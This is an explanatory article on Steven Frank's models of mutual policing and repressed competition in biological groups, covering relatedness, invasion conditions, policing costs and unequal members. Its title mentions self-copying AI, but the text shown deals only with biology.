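# When Policing Evolves: Models of Repressed Competition in Biological Groups and Their Use for Self-Copying AI

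## What is policing in a biological group, and why is its evolution a puzzle?

In evolutionary biology, policing is any costly action by members of a group that reduces competition or cheating by other members. The best-known example is honeybee workers eating the eggs of fellow workers. Biologists study policing as part of the theory of social evolution, which asks how natural selection could have produced groups whose members work together, such as genes in a genome, cells in a body, insects in a colony, or people in a state. Members can usually gain by competing with each other, but this competition usually lowers what the group achieves. From the 1970s on, biologists worked out how traits that limit this competition might evolve. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Irvine, set out a simple general model of the process in a short paper, *Mutual policing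 and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995), and much of the later theory builds on it.

### A shared resource

Parasites that live in one host each turn some of its tissue into offspring. A parasite that grows faster than its neighbours takes a larger share, but fast growth also harms the host, and a host that dies early yields fewer parasites in all. Similarly, the animal that grazes hardest on a common pasture eats best, but if all of them graze hard, the grass grows back thinner. Biologists call this the tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay of that name. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, also counts direct harm that doesn't involve overusing a resource, such as the destruction of a neighbour's eggs.

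Some terms make the problem exact. An individual's fitness is its reproductive success, roughly the number of descendants it contributes to the next generation. Its competitiveness, written z, is how hard it competes for a larger share of the group's resources at the group's expense. Group productivity is the total output that the members share. Frank's starting model combines them in one line, where Z is the average competitiveness in the group:

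w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z)

The first factor is the individual's share of group productivity, relative to an equal share. It is 1 for an individual that competes exactly as hard as the average and 2 for one that competes twice as hard. The second factor is group productivity, which falls from 1 to 0 as average competitiveness rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose ten parasites each have a competitiveness of 0.5 and therefore a fitness of 0.5. If one raises its competitiveness to 0.6, the group average rises only to 0.51, so productivity drops slightly, to 0.49, while that parasite's share rises to about 1.18. Its fitness rises to 0.58, and that of the other nine falls to 0.48. Its descendants inherit the higher competitiveness and spread. But once all ten parasites have a competitiveness of 0.6, each has a fitness of 0.4, lower than at the start.

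The climb stops at an evolutionarily stable strategy, a trait value that no rare mutant with another value can displace. The stable value depends on how closely a parasite resembles its neighbours.

### Relatedness, counted over the whole group

In these models, relatedness describes how an individual is related to its group, which includes the individual itself, rather than how two individuals are related through a family tree. In a large population divided into groups, if members' inherited values for a trait differ by one unit, their groups' means differ by r, the relatedness, on average. On a graph, r is the slope of the group mean against the individual's own value.

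If groups form at random, a member with a high value has neighbours who are on average no different from the rest of the population. But the member itself makes up 1/N of its group of N and raises the group's average, so the slope r is 1/N. That is 0.5 in a pair, 0.1 in a group of ten and 0.01 in a group of a hundred. Frank stressed this in 1996 because readers often assumed that random mixing meant zero relatedness, and so thought his results required groups of kin. In a random group of ten, a parasite bears a tenth of the damage it does to the host, which is enough to restrain it slightly.

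In a group of exact copies, a member with a value one unit higher has neighbours whose values are all one unit higher too. The group average rises by the full unit and r is 1, whatever the size of the group. Families lie in between. If r* is the ordinary relatedness between two different members, the slope is 1/N for the member itself plus r* for the remaining (N − 1)/N of the group. Ten full siblings, with an r* of one half, come to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. (Frank's article prints the sum as 1/N + r*, which serves as an approximation when groups are large or r* is small. Taken literally it would give exact copies a relatedness above 1, which the slope cannot reach.)

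The stable level of competitiveness follows from the fitness formula, which multiplies out to w = z/Z − z. If z rises by a tiny amount, Z rises r times as much, so the first term changes at a rate of 1/Z − rz/Z² and the second at a rate of −1. When all members have the same value, these rates add up to (1 − r)/z − 1. This sum is positive when z is below 1 − r, so more competitive mutants gain, and negative when z is above it. The stable value is therefore 1 − r, where group productivity is r.

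| Group | Relatedness (r) | Stable competitiveness (1 − r) | Group productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 strangers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 strangers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 strangers | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Exact copies, any number | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The exact figures depend on the assumption that productivity falls in a straight line, but the direction of the trend matters more here. Self-restraint is low competitiveness that evolves without enforcement because relatives share the damage. It is complete among copies and nearly absent in a large group of strangers.

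Field biologists had reached the same expectation for copies without the algebra. Alexander (1987), in *The Biology of Moral Systems*, wrote that he knew of no report of conflict within a natural clone, and noted that some aphids die defending their genetically identical neighbours. He also predicted that nine-banded armadillos, which are born in litters of identical siblings, would compete with their littermates only where they might confuse them with young from other litters. Nobody had yet tested this prediction.

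### Why the police should lose

Many cohesive groups, however, are not made of copies. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so her workers are a genetic mixture, and human societies are far more mixed. The earliest cells must have brought together different kinds of self-copying molecules, which had no common descent to restrain them. Reciprocity, in which individuals help those who helped them before, does not explain the cohesion of such groups either, since it usually requires members to recognise each other and remember past dealings. In *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), an interview on Reflections on Papers Past, a website about classic papers, Frank recalled that theorists of the 1980s understood this problem well but had no sufficiently general process to solve it.

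Policing is a candidate because, if members can suppress each other's competition, any of them can leave more descendants only by raising the output of the whole group. But policing takes time or energy, or exposes the member that does it to risk. Suppose ten strangers are at their stable competitiveness of 0.9, with a productivity of 0.1, and one of them starts to invest 0.5 in policing. Each unit of investment lowers its fitness by a tenth. In Frank's models the group's average investment sets the share of competition that is suppressed, which here is 0.05. Productivity rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.145. The nine that don't police each have a fitness of 0.145, while the one that does has 5 per cent less, about 0.138.

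So the police officer raised everyone's fitness but had the lowest fitness in its own group. This holds in every group that contains both kinds, whatever the numbers, because only the individuals that police give up fitness for it, while the whole group shares the benefit. An individual that benefits from policing without contributing to it is a second-order free rider. Unlike a first-order free rider, which takes too much from the pasture, it grazes modestly but leaves the policing to others. If selection compared individuals only with members of their own group, policing could never evolve.

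Selection compares them with the whole population, however, and 0.138 is more than the 0.1 that individuals get in groups with no police at all. A trait can lose inside every mixed group and still spread, provided the groups that contain it do well enough. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, describe the problem in these terms, as selection within groups pulling against selection among groups. (They call restraint "self policing", a label that blurs the line between holding oneself back and holding back others.)

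A model of policing has to treat invasion and persistence separately. Policing invades if it spreads while it is rare, when nearly all of its rivals live in unpoliced groups. It persists if nothing displaces it once it is common, when its rivals are free riders in groups that others already police. In Frank's model, whether policing invades depends on relatedness and on how much fitness individuals lose by policing.

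### Policing that pays at once and punishment that pays later

In the example, the officer's effort to suppress some competition benefited it immediately, because the host or pasture suffered less and the officer drew its share of the larger total. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) separates this from cases in which stopping or harming a selfish neighbour brings no immediate benefit to anyone, which biologists often call punishment. An animal that attacks a neighbour for yesterday's overgrazing does not get the grass back. It gains only if the offender then behaves better or leaves, and only if the punisher or its relatives are still there to benefit. Frank's example is ostracism, in which cooperative members make a sacrifice to expel selfish ones in a first period, then live in a better group during a second.

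Both count as policing in the broad sense of a costly action that reduces competition or cheating, but a model with delayed gains must also include who stays with whom. When insect workers eat other workers' eggs, the behavior fits neither description neatly, because it may change whose sons the colony rears without raising the colony's output.

Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), who study how animal societies manage conflict among unrelated members, use "policing" more narrowly, to mean the impartial monitoring and attempted control of other members' conflicts. Unlike the general models, this definition excludes an individual that only defends its own share.

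### Where the idea came from

The first clear case involved chromosomes. An animal has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, normally gives each copy an equal chance of being passed on. Some chromosomes get into more than half of the eggs or sperm, and they can spread even when they carry genes that harm the animal. This harms the rest of the genome, so selection favours genes that suppress the cheating. Frank's 2003 review credits Egbert Leigh with seeing in 1971 that fair meiosis unites the genome, because no chromosome can then gain except through the success of the whole animal. Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, developed the argument and compared the genome to a parliament that keeps small factions from benefiting at the expense of the whole. Richard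 Alexander applied the idea to people. He argued that large human societies hold together by levelling their members' opportunities to reproduce, through measures such as socially imposed monogamy and graduated income taxes, and he drew the parallel with meiosis himself. His evidence was largely a correlation between such customs and large, cohesive nations, which could have several causes. Still, Frank (2013), in *A new theory of cooperation*, remembered being "stunned" by Alexander's book, and this second example showed him that the idea was general.

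Meanwhile, others had reached the problem from different directions. Francis Ratnieks worked out in 1988 when insect workers should stop each other from reproducing. Leo Buss argued in 1987 that mutation makes the cells of a body diverge, and that animals set aside their reproductive cells early in development to stop rival cell lineages from competing to become eggs or sperm. John Maynard Smith disagreed, replying that the cells of an animal that starts from a single cell are so closely related that restraint should be enough. But in the same discussion, in 1988, he stated the common principle that each time life has formed a higher-level unit, something has had to suppress disruptive selection among the parts. Frank returned to the problem in the early 1990s while asking why some parasites harm their hosts much more than others. He first solved the case in which only competitiveness evolves,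 which gives the formula above. In the 1995 paper, he gave every individual a second inherited trait, its investment in policing, and let the two evolve together. He concluded that social complexity cannot grow through self-restraint alone and requires mutual policing, a stronger claim than Maynard Smith would have made about animal bodies.

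## When does costly policing spread in Frank's model?

In Frank's 1995 model, policing begins with a rare mutant in a population that has none. The mutant spreads only if it leaves more descendants than its rivals. The shared-pasture formula gives the rivals' fitness as w = (z/Z) × (1 − Z), where z is an individual's competitiveness and Z is its group's average. At the stable competitiveness of 1 − r, every individual has a fitness of r. A policing mutant therefore needs a fitness above 0.1 to spread in groups of ten strangers, and above 0.5 in pairs of strangers.

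This baseline does not depend on how much harm each unit of competition does. In the pasture formula, productivity falls by exactly 1 per unit of average competitiveness. *How to Make a Kin Selection Model* (Taylor and Frank, 1996) lets it fall by any constant amount, k. The stable competitiveness is then (1 − r)/k, and productivity is 1 − k × (1 − r)/k, which is still r. If a unit of competition does half as much damage to a host, its parasites evolve to compete twice as hard, and the host is no better off.

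### The formula with policing

Each individual now has a second trait, its policing investment a, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The average investment in its group, including its own, is A, and c is the policing cost, the fitness an individual loses per unit of investment. Frank's formula becomes

w = [A − ca + (1 − A) × z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A) × Z]

The left-hand brackets contain the individual's share of group productivity, relative to an equal share. Policing controls a fraction A of the dealings between members, and everyone gets an equal portion from these, which adds A to the share. In the remaining fraction, 1 − A, members compete as before, and each gets z/Z times an equal portion. The individual then loses ca for its own policing.

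The right-hand brackets contain group productivity. Only competition that escapes policing, (1 − A) × Z, lowers it. Productivity is 1 − Z with no policing, as before, and 1 with full policing, however competitive the members are.

Suppose that a group's average competitiveness is 0.4 and one member's is 0.8. Without policing, the group's productivity is 0.6. The more competitive member takes a double share, so its fitness is 1.2, while a member of average competitiveness has a fitness of 0.6. Now suppose that every member invests 0.5 in policing, and that each unit invested reduces the member's share by 0.1. Productivity rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. The more competitive member's share falls to 0.5 − 0.05 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.45, and its fitness falls slightly to 1.16. The average member has a share of 0.95 and a fitness of 0.76. Policing therefore leaves the average member better off, even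 after the deduction from its share, and reduces the more competitive member's fitness from twice the average member's to about one and a half times.

The police in this model do not look for culprits. They suppress the same fraction of everyone's competition, including their own.

Frank also explained why a slightly competitive mutant cannot take an almost infinite share when nearly everyone else shows restraint and Z is close to zero. The mutant belongs to the group, so it raises Z too, and the ratio z/Z cannot exceed 1/r. In a group of ten, the mutant can take at most the whole output, which is ten equal shares.

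### The condition for invasion

Suppose that nobody polices and that everyone has the stable competitiveness of 1 − r. A rare mutant appears that invests an amount x in policing but is otherwise like the existing population (the residents). How much policing its group has depends on relatedness. In a random group of ten, the mutant polices alone, so the group's average is x/10. In a family of ten, some of its siblings carry the same mutation, so the average is higher. On average, a mutant's group invests rx per member, because r is defined as the slope of the group's average against the individual's own value.

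We can now put these values into the formula. Since all members are equally competitive, z/Z is 1, the terms in A cancel, and the mutant's share is 1 − cx. Productivity is 1 − (1 − rx)(1 − r), which multiplies out to r + rx(1 − r). The mutant's fitness is therefore

w = r × (1 − cx) × [1 + x(1 − r)]

and it spreads if this is more than the residents' fitness, r. That is, the mutant's reduced share, 1 − cx, multiplied by the factor by which productivity grows, 1 + x(1 − r), must come to more than 1. If x is small, this product is very nearly 1 + x(1 − r) − cx, which is above 1 when 1 − r is greater than c. So policing invades when

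r < 1 − c

In pairs of strangers, r is 0.5 and policing invades at any cost below 0.5. In random groups of ten, it invades at any cost below 0.9, so a small amount of policing can benefit an individual even if each unit takes most of its fitness. Among ten full siblings, with an r of 0.55, the limit is 0.45. Among exact copies the limit is zero, because copies have already evolved not to compete and policing has nothing to suppress.

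Frank stressed that the formula does not distinguish between the two sources of r, which are the benefit that returns to the individual that polices, at a rate of 1/N, and the benefit that reaches its relatives. A group of ten strangers has an r of 0.1, and so does a colony of many thousands in which any two members have a relatedness of about 0.1, so policing invades both under the same condition.

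In 1996 Frank also compared residents with a mutant that polices fully (x = 1), for policing costs of 0.1 and 0.25. The table gives the fitness of each, calculated from the formula above.

| Relatedness (r) | Residents, no policing | Full police mutant, c = 0.1 | Full police mutant, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.563 |
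| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.864 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.898 | 0.748 |

At a relatedness of 0.1, the mutant does much better than the residents at either cost. At 0.8 it does better only at the lower cost, and at 0.95 it does worse at both.

A mutant that polices fully faces a slightly stricter condition than one that polices a little, because the cost also takes a percentage of the extra output that policing produces. A mutant that invests x in policing at cost c spreads if r is below 1 − c/(1 − cx). With a cost of 0.1, a full police mutant needs a relatedness below about 0.89, while a very small mutant needs one below 0.9. The gap grows with the cost, and when c is 0.5, a full police mutant can't invade at any relatedness. Among ten strangers, its fitness is 0.095, compared with 0.1 for the residents. A mutant that invests only 0.1 at the same cost has a fitness of about 0.104, so it spreads. When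 the cost is high, policing can therefore evolve only if it begins with modest investments.

The argument so far treats relatedness as an average slope and does not model genes. Brandvain and Wade checked the result with a genetic model in which one gene sets competitiveness, another sets policing, and individuals inherit their variants from their parents in the ordinary way. They calculated how the variants' frequencies change in families of full siblings, where r is 1/2, and half siblings, where r is 1/4. When competitiveness starts at the stable level for each kind of family, a rare variant that adds a little policing spreads only if the cost of policing is below 1/2 among full siblings and 3/4 among half siblings. Both limits equal 1 − r, as in Frank's model.

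### Why low relatedness helps

Policing spreads more easily in Frank's model when relatedness is low, whereas kin selection usually favors sacrifice for the group more strongly when relatedness is high, because the help then produces more descendants who share the helper's genes. In an unpoliced population, however, low relatedness also means that members compete hard and groups produce very little.

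Suppose a group of a hundred strangers has a productivity of 0.01, and one member begins to police fully. It suppresses a hundredth of the group's competition, which nearly doubles productivity, to 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.0199. The policing member gives up a tenth of its share but still ends up with a fitness of about 0.018. In groups where r is 0.95, nearly all of a policing mutant's neighbours police as well, and together they suppress 95 per cent of the competition. But productivity was already 0.95, so it can only rise to about 0.998. This gain of 5 per cent is less than the 10 per cent of its share that each policing member gives up.

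Frank's explanation is that an unpoliced population has fitness r, so when r is low any small boost is enough to give police an advantage. That explains why the threshold exists, but not why it falls exactly at 1 − c. It falls there because, at the stable level of competitiveness, a member gains nothing by competing a little harder. Suppose that a member of a group of ten strangers competes 1 per cent harder. The group's average rises by 0.1 per cent, so the member's share grows by 0.9 per cent. Its fitness does not change, so the extra competition must have reduced the group's productivity by 0.9 per cent. If the member instead invests 0.01 in policing, the group's average investment rises by 0.001, which suppresses 0.1 per cent of the competition and raises productivity by the same 0.9 per cent. At a cost of 0.1 per unit, the member loses only 0.1 per cent of its share.

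For any relatedness r, the corresponding gain is 1 − r per cent and the loss is c per cent, so small investments in policing raise fitness when 1 − r is greater than c. This condition holds for any smooth decline in productivity, because the argument uses only the balance at the stable point. The fitness figures in the table, however, assume that productivity falls in a straight line.

Relatedness therefore has two opposite effects on policing, which we can separate by holding competitiveness fixed. In a group with an average competitiveness of Z and no policing, a mutant that invests slightly in policing gains rZ per unit invested, because its group's average investment rises by r and each unit of that average saves Z of the output. The cost per unit is c(1 − Z), because it comes out of the mutant's share of what the group produces. At a fixed competitiveness of 0.5, policing with a cost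 of c = 0.1 would invade only if r were above 0.1, which means groups of fewer than ten unrelated members. Higher relatedness helps policing in this case, as we would expect from ordinary kin selection. Brandvain and Wade found the same in their genetic model, where, with competitiveness held fixed, selection among families favoured policing about twice as strongly among full siblings as among half siblings.

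But competitiveness is not fixed. It evolves to 1 − r, and once we put this in place of Z, the benefit per unit becomes r(1 − r) and the cost becomes cr. The difference between them is the selection gradient, the rate at which a mutant's fitness rises with a small investment in policing:

r(1 − r) − cr = r(1 − r − c)

Relatedness, r, multiplies both the benefit and the cost of policing, so it drops out of the condition for invasion but still affects the size of the advantage. With a cost of 0.1, the gradient peaks at about 0.2 when r is 0.45. It falls to 0.08 when r is 0.1 and to about 0.009 when r is 0.01, and it approaches zero as r does. In very large groups of strangers, an individual that polices therefore gains almost nothing in absolute terms.

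This does not slow the spread of policing in the model. If a population stays at a constant size, the mutant's spread depends on its fitness relative to the residents', and dividing the gradient by their fitness, r, leaves 1 − r − c, which is largest when r is close to zero. In groups of a thousand strangers, a full police mutant with a cost of 0.1 has a fitness of about 0.0018, 80 per cent more than the residents' 0.001. However, a fixed loss of 0.001, a thousandth of what a member of a perfectly productive group receives, would wipe out this advantage.

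### Policing and average success

If everyone polices fully, a and A are 1. Policing then represses all competition, productivity is 1, and every individual has a fitness of 1 − c. Without policing, everyone has a fitness of r. Full policing therefore raises average fitness when r is below 1 − c, which is also the condition for policing to invade. In a group of ten strangers, full policing with c = 0.1 raises average fitness from 0.1 to 0.9. At a relatedness of 0.95, it would lower average fitness from 0.95 to 0.9, but policing can't invade at that relatedness.

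In Frank's model, policing spreads when rare in exactly those populations that would be better off with full policing than with none. Natural selection doesn't always benefit the population this way. Without policing, for example, competitiveness rises to 1 − r at everyone's expense. The result compares only no policing with full policing. Average fitness need not rise at every step in between, because members evolve to compete harder as policing spreads.

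### The assumptions

The 1995 paper used a mathematical shortcut that Frank had not yet published. He recalled in the interview with Reflections on Papers Past that the new result prompted him to write to Peter Taylor, a mathematician at Queen's University in Ontario, and that they worked out the details together. Biologists usually find a stable trait value by setting a derivative to zero, which identifies where a slight change in an individual's trait would no longer raise its fitness. This seemed not to work among relatives, because an unusual individual is likely to have unusual neighbours, who also affect its fitness. Taylor and Frank showed that ordinary calculus is enough. Their method treats the group's average trait value as a function of the individual's value, differentiates fitness, and replaces the slope of that function with relatedness. The result matches that of the older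 inclusive fitness method, which adds up an act's effects on everyone it touches, weighting each by relatedness.

This replacement is reasonable only when variation in the trait is small, which in practice means that mutations have small effects. The condition r < 1 − c therefore describes evolution by many small steps. When mutations are larger, the stricter condition above applies, and policing may fail to begin where it would have begun through small steps. The method also requires fitness to change smoothly with the traits. For example, it would not work for a herd grazing right at the critical level where its pasture suddenly collapses.

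Frank also assumed that competitiveness and policing vary independently. They might not if the genes for the two traits tended to occur together, or if one gene affected both, as it could if more aggressive animals made better police. A small side effect on competitiveness would hardly matter when policing first appears, because competitiveness is then at its stable point, where a slight change makes almost no difference to fitness. It could matter more later, since selection for policing would then change competitiveness too. Frank thought the assumption was a good approximation when mutations are small and genetic variation is low, but he warned in his 2003 review that otherwise the model does not fully describe how the two traits change. Brandvain and Wade's genetic model offers some support, since selection in it created no association between the genes for competing and for policing.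 But each gene in that model affected only one trait, so the model cannot show what happens when one gene affects both.

The policing cost matters most for the conclusion about low relatedness. Frank's formula subtracts ca from an individual's share, then multiplies the result by group productivity, so an individual that polices loses little in a group that produces little. Among a hundred strangers, an individual that polices fully at a cost of 0.1 gives up a tenth of 0.0199, or about 0.002. In a fully productive group it would give up 0.1, fifty times as much, for the same policing. In 1996 Frank moved the cost out of the share and into a separate factor, 1 − ca, but group productivity still multiplies it, and the condition for invasion stays the same.

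For some kinds of policing, it is realistic that the cost shrinks when the group does badly. An animal that risks its life to stop a fight stands to lose only its future offspring, and it would have few of those in a failing group. An animal also loses less by spending an hour away from grazing when there is hardly any grass. But if an animal burns a fixed amount of energy on policing, or a microbe builds a toxin from a fixed amount of material, the cost stays the same however the group does. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, identified the shrinking cost as an implicit assumption of Frank's model. When they dropped it, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

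## How far does policing go, and who pays for it?

Once policing has begun to spread, members evolve a different level of competitiveness because part of their competitive effort has no effect. This changes what an individual gains by policing. In Frank's first formula, w = [A − ca + (1 − A) × z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A) × Z], policing and competitiveness drive each other up.

### Competing harder under the police

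Suppose that every member invests the same amount, A, in policing, and that one member becomes slightly more competitive. Only the unpoliced fraction, 1 − A, is open to competition, so each unit of extra competitiveness adds (1 − A)(1 − r)/z to its share. The gain in fitness is this amount times group productivity, which we can call G. But the group's average competitiveness also rises, by r, and productivity falls by r(1 − A). The member bears this loss in proportion to its share, 1 − cA. Both sides contain the factor 1 − A, which cancels, so the gain and the loss balance when

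(1 − r) × G/z = r × (1 − cA)

Policing therefore reduces the reward for competing and the damage from it by the same proportion. It also makes the group more productive, so a larger share is worth more, and stable competitiveness rises. As A approaches 1, G also approaches 1, and the balance becomes

z = (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]

Frank gave this limit in 1996. For ten strangers with a policing cost c of 0.1, the limit on competitiveness is 10, compared with a stable value of 0.9 without policing. Brandvain and Wade reached the same limit with their genetic model, where competitiveness approaches 1/(1 − c) among full siblings and 3/(1 − c) among half siblings.

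The limit depends on where the cost of policing enters the formula. If the cost is a separate factor, as in Frank's revised version, the 1 − c disappears and the limit is (1 − r)/r, which is 9 for the same ten strangers. Frank wrote that the two versions have the same quantitative consequences, which is true of the condition for invasion but not quite of this limit.

The limit is the value that competitiveness approaches as policing nears completion. At exactly A = 1, nothing is open to competition, so the gain and the loss are both zero and selection no longer acts on competitiveness, which could then drift up or down.

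Policing keeps rising because the condition that let it invade still holds. A member that polices slightly more loses c × G per unit of extra policing. Its group's average investment rises by r, which saves rz of the output, and the member receives 1 − cA of what is saved. By the balance above, rz(1 − cA) equals (1 − r) × G, so the net gain is G × (1 − r − c). This is positive at every level of policing if r is below 1 − c, as long as competitiveness keeps up with its stable value. The table gives an example with ten strangers and c = 0.1.

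| Average policing (A) | Stable competitiveness (z) | Group productivity | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 4.97 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 9.08 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

Most of the benefit comes at high levels of policing. Suppressing half of all competition raises productivity only from 0.10 to 0.17, because members compete almost twice as hard in the half that remains.

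Frank called this combination a double standard. Each individual supports general fairness by putting some of its own resources into policing, but still tries to take more than its fair share wherever policing doesn't prevent it. Both traits raise its fitness.

### What happens when the police leave

A competitiveness of 10 would be impossible without policing, because productivity would be 1 − 10, and productivity cannot be negative. Frank compared this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth because the surrounding water balances it, but makes the fish explode at the surface. Similarly, members of a policed group put a great deal of effort into competing, much of it into evading the police, and the same effort would ruin a group without policing.

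Losing only part of its policing can reduce a group's productivity to zero. This happens if ten strangers with a competitiveness of 10 cut their policing from 1 to 0.9, because a tenth of their competition then goes unpoliced. The table's productivity of 0.5 for the same level of policing applies only after competitiveness has evolved back down to 4.97.

High competitiveness also protects policing against free riders. In a fully policed group, a member that polices slightly less saves c per unit of policing it withholds, but loses rz(1 − c) to the competition this allows. Policing persists as long as that loss is larger than c. In a group of ten unrelated members with c = 0.1, this requires a competitiveness z above about 1.1. If competitiveness drifted below that level, free riders would spread, and as policing declined, selection would favour competing again.

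*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) reviews several genetic cases in which harmful competition reappears once its suppressor is missing. The P element is a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. American populations evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years, but biologists discovered it in the 1970s because some crosses with females that lacked the element produced defective offspring. In the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, some genes outside the cell nucleus can make a plant male-sterile. Nuclear genes suppress this effect in natural populations, so botanists rarely see it there, but it appears when they cross the plant with a related species. These cases support the idea that competitive traits can survive unseen under suppression, but they don't show that suppression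 made the traits stronger, as it does in Frank's model.

Brandvain and Wade doubted that many populations would reach full policing. When a single gene controls each trait, they found stable mixtures of individuals that police and individuals that don't, and of stronger and weaker competitors. New mutations can move a population out of such a mixture, but only if they arise in a suitable order, because a mutation that would help at one level of competitiveness may be lost at another. They estimated that the number of generations needed is roughly the square of the inverse of the mutation rate. At one mutation in 100,000, that is ten billion generations, and they concluded that few species would last long enough. Populations that already vary in many genes might move faster, but the argument gives a reason to expect species to differ in their levels of policing even when policing reduces their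 fitness by the same amount.

### When competing has a cost

So far, members have been able to raise their competitiveness for free, apart from the damage to the group. Frank considered this unrealistic, since growing faster or fighting harder takes energy. His revised formula, which he used again in his 2003 review, adds a cost of competing, d, the fitness that an individual loses per unit of its own competitiveness:

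w = (1 − ca − dz) × [A + (1 − A) × z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A) × Z]

The first brackets contain the individual's vigour, which policing and competing reduce. The other two contain its share and the group's productivity, as before.

With this change, policing usually settles somewhere between 0 and 1. When the police suppress nearly all competition, a competitive member gains almost nothing from competing but still spends the full effort, so competitiveness declines. With less competition to suppress, policing brings less benefit, and members that police slightly less do better. Once policing has fallen far enough, competing becomes advantageous again. The two traits settle at levels where changing either one brings no advantage.

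Frank solved the equations numerically for relatedness of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 over a range of both costs, and published the results as surface plots. The table gives some points calculated from the same formula.

| Relatedness (r) | Policing cost (c) | Cost of competing (d) | Policing (a) | Competitiveness (z) | Group productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.995 |
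| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

As the burden of policing grows, members do less of it. Competitiveness first rises, because there is more to compete for, and then falls, because members need less effort to overcome the police. In the first three rows it goes from 0.21 to 1.58 and then to 1.29. With no policing at all, it would be 0.94.

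A higher cost of competing reduces both competitiveness and policing, as the second, fourth and fifth rows show. It can also make the group less productive. Among twenty strangers, raising d from 0.01 to 0.3 cuts productivity from 0.94 to 0.34, because policing falls much further than competitiveness does. Closer relatives compete less, and they don't police at all when policing has a high cost, as in the last row.

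Even a small cost of competing prevents most of the escalation. In this version of the formula, the limit on competitiveness among twenty strangers is 19 if competing has no cost, but 2.13 if the cost is 0.01. When policing is nearly complete, members gain so little from competing that a small cost outweighs it, so competitiveness falls until the police barely gain from their work. How much a group would suffer without its police therefore depends on both costs. In the first row, removing the police would lower productivity from 0.995 to 0.79, while in the second it would destroy the group's output, because competitiveness is above 1.

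Frank assumed that if the police suppress a fight, the group recovers everything it would have lost. El Mouden and colleagues found that full policing also does not evolve when the group recovers only part of the loss.

### Unequal members

In the same 1996 paper, Frank asked who does the policing when some members are stronger or better fed than others. He replaced the 1 in the vigour brackets with k, the individual's resources, which average 1 across the group. He assumed that differences in k come from the environment, not genes, that every group has the same mix of resource levels, and that individuals can adjust their behaviour to their own resources.

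A member gains from policing in proportion to its vigour, because vigour multiplies everything it receives from a more productive group. But a unit of policing takes the same amount, c, from the vigour of a rich member as from that of a poor one. It therefore pays a member with more vigour than its neighbours to police more, and this uses up the excess. The balance comes when everyone has the same vigour left. All members compete equally hard, and each one's investment in policing is

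a = a* + (k − 1)/c

where a* is the level at which everyone would police if they had equal resources. The member's resource deviation, k − 1, is divided by the policing cost, so when policing is cheap, a small difference in resources makes a large difference in behaviour.

In groups of twenty strangers with both costs at 0.1, the average investment in policing, a*, is 0.75. If half the members have 7.5 per cent more resources than average and the other half 7.5 per cent less, each member's investment shifts from that average by 0.075/0.1 = 0.75. The richer members therefore invest 1.5 and the poorer ones nothing. (An individual can invest more than 1 because only the group's average sets the share of competition that is suppressed.) With a policing cost of 0.5, a* is 0.30 and the same difference in resources shifts investment by only 0.15, so the richer members invest 0.45 and the poorer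 ones 0.15.

Frank concluded that members with more resources take over social control, and noted that Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker had reached a similar conclusion in 1995 about dominant animals that punish weaker ones. But in Frank's model, these members gain no advantage over the others. They put their whole surplus into policing, so everyone ends with the same fitness, about 0.46 in the example where policing uses fewer resources. In his 2003 review, Frank suggested that the strong might also police more because they may receive most of the group's reproduction and can control weaker members more easily. The formula includes neither reason, since resources change only how much a member can put into policing.

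The rule for each member's investment holds only if it gives nobody a negative amount. In the example, this limits the deviation to 7.5 per cent. When members differed more than this, or average policing was low, Frank found numerically that relatively weak members contributed nothing and strong ones contributed. He thought there was probably a cut-off in resources below which members do not police and above which they police more as their resources increase, but he had no formal proof.

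Frank also left open how to interpret relatedness, r, in this model. This causes little trouble among strangers, because r then counts only the individual's own effect on the group's average. In a family, however, a gene that makes its carriers police when they are rich has no effect in siblings that happen to be poor, so those siblings do not add to the policing as r would suggest. Frank argued that such details do not change his main conclusion that small differences in resources lead to large differences in policing.

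### One powerful partner

Inequality can go so far that one partner polices others without competing against them at all. Many animals carry symbionts, organisms that live in or on their bodies. Aphids, for example, can live on plant sap because bacteria inside them make the amino acids that the sap lacks. The bacteria in a host compete to be passed on to other hosts, and this competition can harm the host. Frank called it domestication when a host takes control of its symbionts. In *Models of symbiosis* (Frank, 1997), he suggested that such dominance may explain why mitochondria, the former bacteria that supply our cells with energy, usually come from only one parent.

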